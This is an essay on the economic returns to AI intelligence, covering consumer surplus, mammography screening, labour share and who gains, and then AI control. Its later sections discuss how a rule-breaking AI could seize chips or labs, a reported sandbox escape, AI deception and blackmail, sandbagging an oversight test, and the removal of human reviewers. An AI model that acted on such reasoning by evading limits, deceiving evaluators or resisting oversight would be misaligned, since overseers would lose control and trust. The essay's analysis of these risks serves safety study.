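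The researchers asked about giving up every AI tool, so they learned much less about the value of the next improvement. The median rose from $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 to $11.40 in March 2026 as models improved, but people also had time to find more uses for them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average user valued AI slightly less than before. This could mean that a smarter chatbot now adds little for most people, but new users may also have less need for AI, and people on free plans may not have tried the best models.

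Anyone deciding whether to train a better model needs to know the marginal return, because people will keep the benefit of existing models whether or not the new one is trained. But AI as a whole may have helped people a lot even if the marginal return is low.

### Health that GDP does not count

GDP counts goods and services at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that better health often doesn't show up in GDP either, while spending on repairs and cleanup after accidents and pollution can raise it. Measuring AI's return in GDP could therefore miss a large benefit and count some harms as gains.

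Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a good example of a benefit best measured in health. Two radiologists normally read each X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one in which AI decided whether each X-ray needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot cancers. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to the two methods. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

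This is close to a marginal return in the strict sense. Random assignment had made the two groups of women alike, and both had the same kind of X-ray, so the improvement came from reading the X-rays better. Radiologists also spent less time on the work.

Very little of the gain would show up in GDP. Hospitals might pay for fewer hours of reading scans, and a woman might need less expensive treatment if doctors caught her cancer early, so total spending could even fall.

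The size of the health benefit is less certain than the rise in detection, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers found between screenings is a better sign of benefit, since these are often more dangerous. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference, about 11 cancers among 53,000 women, could be due to chance. The trial does not yet show how many lives AI would save.

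Researchers could value results like these in quality-adjusted life years, as Jones suggests. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a condition that people judge half as good counts as 0.5. Suppose AI prevents 20 late diagnoses among every 100,000 women, each prevention is worth two quality-adjusted years, and a health service values each of those years at $50,000. The gain is then $2 million, or $20 per woman. If the AI costs $4 per woman, the benefit is five times the cost. The health service can compare that ratio with the return on a new drug or a faster ambulance.

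Such weights don't reflect how gains are distributed, since a sum of life years is the same whether ten people gain one year each or one person gains ten. They usually exclude the effect of an illness on the patient's family. They can also count an extra year for a disabled person as worth less than one for somebody else, which many people consider unjust.

Another drawback of valuing life by what people would pay to avoid a risk of death is that rich people can pay more. Amodei puts annual GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If the value of a life year rose in proportion to income, a year of life in the United States would count as much as 37 in sub-Saharan Africa, and using AI to develop a malaria vaccine might look like a poor investment.

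Leaving the weights out would still be worse, because a researcher who counts only output in effect gives zero weight to any health benefit that nobody pays for.

### Who receives the gains?

Even a perfectly weighted total would not show who had benefited. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income, which is the sum of wages, profits and other income from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

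A falling share does not have to mean falling pay. Writing as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein gives a simple equation:

% change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If productivity grows by 3 per cent and average pay by 1 per cent after inflation, labour's share of income falls by about 2 per cent, for example from 50 to 49 per cent, even though workers earn more on average. Because the share depends on average pay, it could also hold steady while the highest earners pulled ahead of everyone else.

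Most of the decline also came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses a different measure, which is also at a record low. That measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the decline since 2000 comes from how income is classified, because changes in tax law encouraged business owners to take their earnings as profits instead of pay. Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026) reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom and came from older automation, cost-cutting and ordinary investment.

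The 49.6 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that AI has taken income from workers. It matters more as a starting point, because if AI raises profits further, most of the money will go to a small part of the population unless ownership or taxes change. Barr (2026) notes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the richest tenth of American households hold 59 per cent of wealth and the poorer half hold less than 3 per cent.

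Who gains from AI depends partly on how easily it replaces other inputs. In a competitive market, the owners of an input earn its marginal product for every unit they supply. The table applies this rule to the formula with two equally weighted inputs and P = 1.

| Case | Output | Income from intelligence | Income from the other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I = 10, complements (θ = −1) | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
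| I = 10, substitutes (θ = 0.5) | 4.33 | 3.29 | 1.04 |

When the inputs are complements, the owners of AI earn less after it becomes ten times as abundant, and nearly all of the output goes to whoever supplies the bottleneck, which might be nurses and electricians or the owners of land and laboratories. When the inputs are substitutes, the marginal return to intelligence stays high and three quarters of output goes to the owners of AI, although the other suppliers also double their income. A high return can therefore indicate that AI's owners will receive most of the gain. Haver Analytics expects something like this if AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers, because firms would then buy so much AI that capital's share of income would rise even as the price of AI fell.

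Who benefits also depends on competition. Suppose an agency spends $100 on a translation and sells it for $110, and AI cuts its costs to $40. With many rival agencies, the price would fall to a little over $40, and customers would get most of the saving. An agency without rivals could keep charging $110. If a single developer controlled the AI, it could charge the agency nearly $60 a translation and take most of the gain itself. AI saves $60 per translation in all three cases, and in each a translator may lose the work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that powerful firms may keep savings from customers and that licence terms may squeeze the smaller firms that depend on them.

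Nobody has measured fully how the gains are divided among developers, firms, workers and customers, but researchers have studied parts of the division. Consumers seem to be doing well from chatbots, since their estimated surplus is about twelve times what developers earn from these products. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison for 2024, with a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion. These comparisons are of little use for judging AI that businesses buy, where the benefit reaches households only through prices, wages or profits.

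*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a study by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mainly to large firms, and industries became more concentrated.

The evidence on workers' productivity is much better than the evidence on their pay. Barr describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and improved the quality by 18 per cent. Those who had done worst without AI gained the most. An employer could respond with higher wages, shorter hours or fewer staff, and the experiment was not designed to show which. ProMarket argues that most of the surplus goes to capital even where AI increases both output and jobs. In a model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026),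 workers whom AI can fully replace earn no more than the AI costs, so their wages fall as its price falls.

The present division of the gains may not last. Daco points out that a handful of companies took most of the early gains from computing in the 1990s, before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. But AI needs far more capital than software did, and Barr thinks using AI to develop better AI could give the leading companies an unprecedented advantage. He also says that AI has displaced few workers so far, and that nobody knows how widely people will share the benefits.

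### Gains at someone else's expense

Some uses of intelligence mainly move money from one person to another. Suppose a trader's AI analyzes a company's accounts and works out, an hour before anyone else, that a block of its shares is worth $1 million more than the market price. The trader buys the shares and makes $1 million, which the sellers would otherwise have had. Society gains only a more accurate share price for an hour, and it loses whatever the trader spent on the AI.

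The private return is the gain to the person who uses the intelligence. The social return also includes the effects on everyone else:

social return = private return + gains to others − losses to others

If a better model lets a fraudster steal $100,000 a month instead of $50,000, the private return to the upgrade is $50,000 a month. The victims lose that extra $50,000, so the social return is zero even if we count the fraudster's gain as a benefit. It is negative once we include the victims' distress and the money other people spend to protect themselves.

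Honest work can also impose losses on others. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which AI makes content almost free to produce, but the volume of new material makes good content harder to find. More AI always raises total welfare if this "information pollution" is mild, but if it is severe, welfare rises at first and then falls as AI use grows. The model shows that such a fall is possible, but we would have to measure the pollution to know which case we are in.

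Private returns can also greatly understate the benefit to people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century, while the rest went to other people. If an AI-designed vaccine followed that pattern, the developer's profit would be a tiny part of its value. So private returns probably understate the benefit of AI in medical research and overstate it in high-speed trading, and an average across both would be hard to interpret.

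### From returns to benefit

Amodei proposed the concept to find what limits progress, not to measure welfare. *Machines of Loving Grace* addresses many of these objections separately. After predicting cures for most diseases, Amodei asks whether everyone will have access to them. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for poorer countries, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

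He is less hopeful about peace and democracy, because AI can help both sides of a conflict and seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He also expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the current economic system no longer makes sense, and says society will need to discuss what should replace it. None of these views depends on whether the return to intelligence is high in biology.

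This is a good defence of the concept as Amodei uses it. To get from a return to a benefit, we would need something like

benefit = Σ wᵢ·Δbᵢ

where Δbᵢ is the change in person i's well-being compared with what would have happened without the AI, and wᵢ is the weight we give that person. The sum has to include people who lose, for whom Δbᵢ is negative, and improvements such as better health that nobody buys or sells. Data can help with Δbᵢ, but choosing the weights is a moral decision.

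We need more than the marginal return to estimate Δbᵢ. Suppose smarter AI produces a vaccine five years sooner for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If everyone at risk could get the vaccine immediately and it always worked, having it five years sooner would save 500,000 lives. If only a tenth of them could get it during those years, it would save 50,000. The return to intelligence in vaccine research would be the same in both cases.

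## Does a low return mean that people stay in control?

Amodei expects decreasing marginal returns to intelligence, but he does not conclude that people will stay in control. A low return might suggest that even an AI much smarter than any person could not gain much power over people, because its extra intelligence would achieve little. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses that can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

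The best counterargument he can find is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build robots. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. The shortages of factories and materials that hold back output would also hold back robot building, but they offer less protection against hijacking cars or giving people orders, because neither depends on new factories or materials.

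### Limits that only an obedient AI accepts

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei counts laws and human consent among the limits on intelligence. He explains that an aligned AI, one that pursues what people intend, would not want to break laws, harm people or disrupt society. An unaligned AI, he adds, would bring us "back to talking about risks". The low returns he expects in some fields are therefore partly the returns to an obedient AI. An AI that ignored the rules would have more plans to choose from:

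best result from permitted plans ≤ best result from all plans

A researcher who measures the return with obedient models learns only how much intelligence helps a model that stays within the resources it is given. Suppose an AI has to finish a large calculation and its budget pays for 1,000 chips. A smarter, obedient model might write better code and finish 5 per cent sooner. A model willing to break into other companies' data centres might use 20,000 chips. The 5 per cent gain is correct for the obedient model, but it can't be used to estimate how much sooner the other model would finish.

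A low return to intelligence can even increase what an AI would gain by breaking the rules. In the formula for bottlenecks, with θ = −1, P = 1 and I = 10, the marginal product of intelligence is 0.017 and that of physical input is 1.65, about a hundred times as much. An AI that cared only about output would gain far more by acquiring laboratories, machines or computing power than by becoming smarter, and if it obeyed the rules, it would have to buy them or ask for them.

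How much the rules hold AI back depends on which limits matter most. In his reply on Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that legal and institutional constraints bind more tightly than Amodei thinks. If he is right, a law-abiding AI will change the world slowly, but one that broke the law would be held back less. If physical limits matter most, an AI would gain less by breaking the law, because processes such as cell growth would still take just as long.

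Breaking rules also creates new obstacles. The owner of a hacked data centre may notice and disconnect it, and an AI that has to hide cannot openly hire staff or sign contracts. For many tasks, a law-breaking AI would probably achieve less than an obedient one. The inequality above compares only the best plans and assumes that the AI can carry them out.

Whether an AI would want to break the rules is a separate question. Amodei rejects the argument that training must eventually make AI seek power, because it depends on models pursuing a single goal with perfect consistency. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. But he also says AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software around them, and he thinks some such behaviour could become persistent and destructive as models grow more capable. A person could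 also direct an obedient AI to break the law, in which case the limit depends on that person's scruples.

### When only the difference counts

Output measures what an AI adds to the world, but power often depends on who wins. Suppose two sides with strengths a and b compete, and the chance that the first side wins is

a⁴ / (a⁴ + b⁴)

With equal strengths, each side wins half of the time. If the first side is 20 per cent stronger, a⁴ is 2.07 times b⁴, and the first side wins about 67 per cent of the time. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so doubling both changes nothing. Economists use formulas of this shape to study lawsuits, lobbying and wars. The exponent of 4 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the right one for AI and people. A higher exponent means that luck matters less. With an exponent of 1, a 20 per cent edge would win 55 per cent of contests, and with an exponent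 of 10 it would win 86 per cent.

A contest can reward intelligence that adds little to output. In the example, with θ = −1 and P = 1, raising intelligence from 10 to 12 raises output by only 1.5 per cent. The effect on the chance of winning depends on what "strength" means in the contest.

| What strength consists of | First side's strength relative to the second | First side's chance of winning |
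|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone (12 against 10) | 1.2 | 67% |
| Output (1.85 against 1.82) | 1.015 | 51.5% |
| Intelligence × resources, with a tenth of the second side's resources | 0.12 | 0.02% |

The top row fits contests in which both sides have similar resources and the better plan usually wins, such as chess, a negotiation, or an attempt to break into a well-defended computer network. The middle row is closer to a long war decided by each side's factory output. There, the bottleneck on output also limits power, so the reassuring argument holds. The bottom row describes a clever AI that starts with very little. It would almost certainly lose an open fight, so it would have to choose contests where resources mattered less, or gain resources first.

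People would also rarely face an AI without help from other AI systems. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. In the formula, b would then be the combined strength of people and the AI they trust. If the two sides' AI systems were about equally capable, people's greater resources could let them win. This defence fails if the trusted systems share the fault that made the other one dangerous, as they might if the same company trained them all.

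Contests also keep the demand for intelligence high. When two sides are evenly matched, a 1 per cent edge in intelligence raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point, whether both have an intelligence of 10 or 10,000. Two rival companies or armies would therefore have reason to keep improving their AI long after the improvements had almost stopped adding to output. Even if equal improvements gave neither side an advantage, a side that stopped alone would become less likely to win.

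### When human work is the bottleneck

Low returns to intelligence often mean that people still do essential tasks, which gives them some power because nothing gets finished without them. It also makes their work the most profitable to automate. In Jones's model of research, with θ = −1 and infinitely productive machines, halving the share of tasks that people still do quadruples the ceiling on progress.

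Some of the tasks left to people will be oversight, such as reading an AI's work, approving its actions and stopping it when something looks wrong. Suppose oversight makes up 5 per cent of the tasks people do in research today. Handing that 5 per cent to machines now would raise the ceiling from 2.25 to 2.49 times today's rate, a gain of 11 per cent. Once machines have taken over 90 per cent of human tasks, but none of the oversight, oversight will be half of what people still do. Handing it over would then raise the ceiling from 225 to 900 times today's rate.

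The amount of checking is the same in both cases, but keeping people in charge of it slows research far more in the second. If machines were infinitely productive, handing over the checking would make research four times as fast. If they were 100 times as productive as today's, it would make research about 75 per cent faster, raising it from 59 to 103 times today's rate.

Jones's model has no term for losing control, so these figures show only the benefit of removing people. A laboratory that lets AI check AI may miss faults that ruin its projects or its reputation, so it has a reason to keep human reviewers. The pressure to remove them will be greatest where AI's checking seems good enough and other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

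Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early stages of such a change. The company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI because this speeds up its work, and its agents can now hand over hours of work to other agents. Its engineers produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An engineer who previously had just enough time to read every line could now read only an eighth of the code in the same time. People have more to check even if the extra code does not bring a matching increase in useful work. Anthropic says that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, and that this makes monitoring much more important.

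Some AI company leaders say they do not want to remove people altogether. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its headline from a statement of OpenAI's goals by Altman and Pachocki. These leaders may well mean it, but a company will find it hard to keep people involved when a rival that removes more of them can move several times as fast.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this concern from research to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people could lose influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Losing influence in one area could also worsen the losses in others. For example, a company that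 earned its money with few employees could spend some of it lobbying for laws that favoured automation.

In their account, a low return to intelligence offers some protection as long as it comes from a need for human work. An AI that cannot nurse patients or repair power lines leaves nurses and electricians with bargaining power. But their high wages would attract investment in robots that could do the same work. The harder the work is to automate, the more time the bottleneck gives people.

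The argument may underrate the power people have by law. Pensioners keep the vote after they stop working, and children have rights before they start. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Many of these governments are unaccountable, but Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, so its example does not test the case that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

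### Control through permissions

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also think the level of intelligence is the wrong thing to look at, but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more power, because they have better tools and institutions. Similarly, a very capable AI has little power unless someone gives it access to money, machines or other people's computers, so control depends on what people allow AI to do.

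They would rely on methods that engineers already use for other risky systems. One is to give a program only the access its task requires. For example, a supermarket's AI might be able to read stock levels and propose orders but need a manager's approval to spend more than $10,000. A smarter version would propose better orders but still need approval. Other methods include audits, monitoring, and automatic cut-outs that stop a system when it behaves unusually. None of these methods requires developers to be certain about an AI's goals.

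Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will have to prove reliable before people give it more authority. A company is unlikely to put a system in charge of a power station, for example, until the system has done less important work reliably. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying, supervising and checking what AI does, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. Companies have a commercial reason to keep control, because an AI that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product. Where that reason is too weak, governments can require human oversight.

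This is a strong reply to the idea that intelligence automatically brings power. It holds even if returns are high, since a tightly restricted AI could make enormous contributions to mathematics without access to the outside world. It is also the best explanation of why the AI in the bottom row of the contest table might stay there.

The reply is weaker where an AI needs broad permissions to be useful, as Amodei's powerful AI does. Forbidding it to order materials or direct experiments would make it safer, but would also remove much of what lets it speed up biology. As AI becomes more capable, each restriction prevents more useful work, and the pressure to lift it grows. Jones's model suggests that this pressure could become very large just when few tasks are left for people to do.

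A capable system may also get around limits on what it is permitted to do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models for a time, so it still had control after that barrier failed. We cannot tell from one case whether the remaining barriers would hold against a much more capable model.

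### Altman and Brockman's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of restriction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) becomes relative to people. They want AI to increase what people can do, and they treat this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit it.

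They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers can relax as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also propose that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before AI passes each threshold. The proposal includes even well-behaved AI because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. For example, an obedient AI might present a 10,000-page plan for reorganising a country's power grid. Officials who could not follow the plan could still approve it, but they would not really be deciding what happened.

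Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argue that companies must follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause had "a real competitive cost". Shared rules would weaken the incentive to remove people, because a company loses less by keeping human reviewers if its rivals have to keep them too.

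The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a threshold that moves only when there is good evidence of safety can still stop a company. But if each company judges its own evidence, the companies with the most to gain from moving a threshold will decide when to move it.

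In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. He uses "handoverism" for plans that end with AI running the world, and thinks most companies dislike that outcome but have no better plan. Other than not building superintelligence, he thinks the alternatives he knows of would be worse or would soon fail. His criticism matters most for the later thresholds. Human reviewers may be able to monitor a model slightly smarter than they are, but the limits can keep rising only if oversight keeps improving.

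A shared limit could also help by keeping the leading companies' AI systems at similar levels. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer. In the contest formula, a company whose AI was only as strong as its rivals' would win half of its contests with each of them. The limit would do less for people without such AI, since they would face several systems more capable than themselves instead of one.

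### Could any measure set the limit?

Limiting how far AI may exceed people requires a way to compare the two. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, that people are worse than even fairly small models of that time at predicting the next piece of a text. Those models were plainly less capable than people at most other things. Perplexity can therefore rank models against each other, but the human score is a poor guide to where AI overtakes people.

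Developers could agree on a perplexity cap without using the human score, much as a speed limit works without measuring the exact danger of every car. Kaplan's objections to perplexity suggest that models would keep getting more dangerous under a fixed cap, because reinforcement learning improves them without lowering their perplexity. Ivanov infers from the progress of open models at fixed perplexity that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress, so two years of progress would take at most about four. It could take less if companies moved researchers from training that lowers perplexity to training that doesn't, and Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would hold in that case. A cap would therefore slow AI progress but would not keep AI below any particular level.

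The marginal return to intelligence would be an even worse basis for limiting AI capability. Nobody can measure it until a model is doing real work, and it changes when other inputs change. A rule that allowed more capable AI wherever the return was low would also allow it where people could lose control, since the return can be low even when there is a large advantage in a contest or a strong incentive to replace people.

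A speed limit can be set in days, so it avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. In an essay published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei suggests legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. Reece quotes its commitment not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training, and notes that Amodei's essay also refers to a delay of more than 60 days.

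The shorter delay, 14 days, would have little effect at first. If each generation of AI took 60 days to produce the next, the delay would stretch the cycle to at most 74 days. If a generation took only 7 days, the delay could triple the cycle to 21 days. Older models can continue the research during the delay, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The rule gives people more time to study each model, but it doesn't limit how capable a model eventually becomes.

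Regulators could also measure oversight directly. Researchers would ask a model to hide 100 harmful changes in otherwise useful work, then count how many the human reviewers and their tools found. If the reviewers found 95 with the old model and only 70 with the new one, the developer would have to improve its oversight before using the new model widely. This test would fit Altman and Brockman's first threshold without needing a unit of intelligence. It would also measure the difference between the reviewers' and the AI's abilities, which is what matters in a contest. With the illustrative exponent of 4, the reviewers would need to be about 2.1 times as good at finding the changes as the AI was at hiding them to catch 95 per cent.

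The result would be reliable only if the model tried its best, because a model that deliberately did a poor job of hiding its changes would make the reviewers look better at finding them than they were. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous tendency may not appear during testing. Evaluators would therefore need enough access to compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary work, and to examine how it reaches its decisions as well as what it produces.
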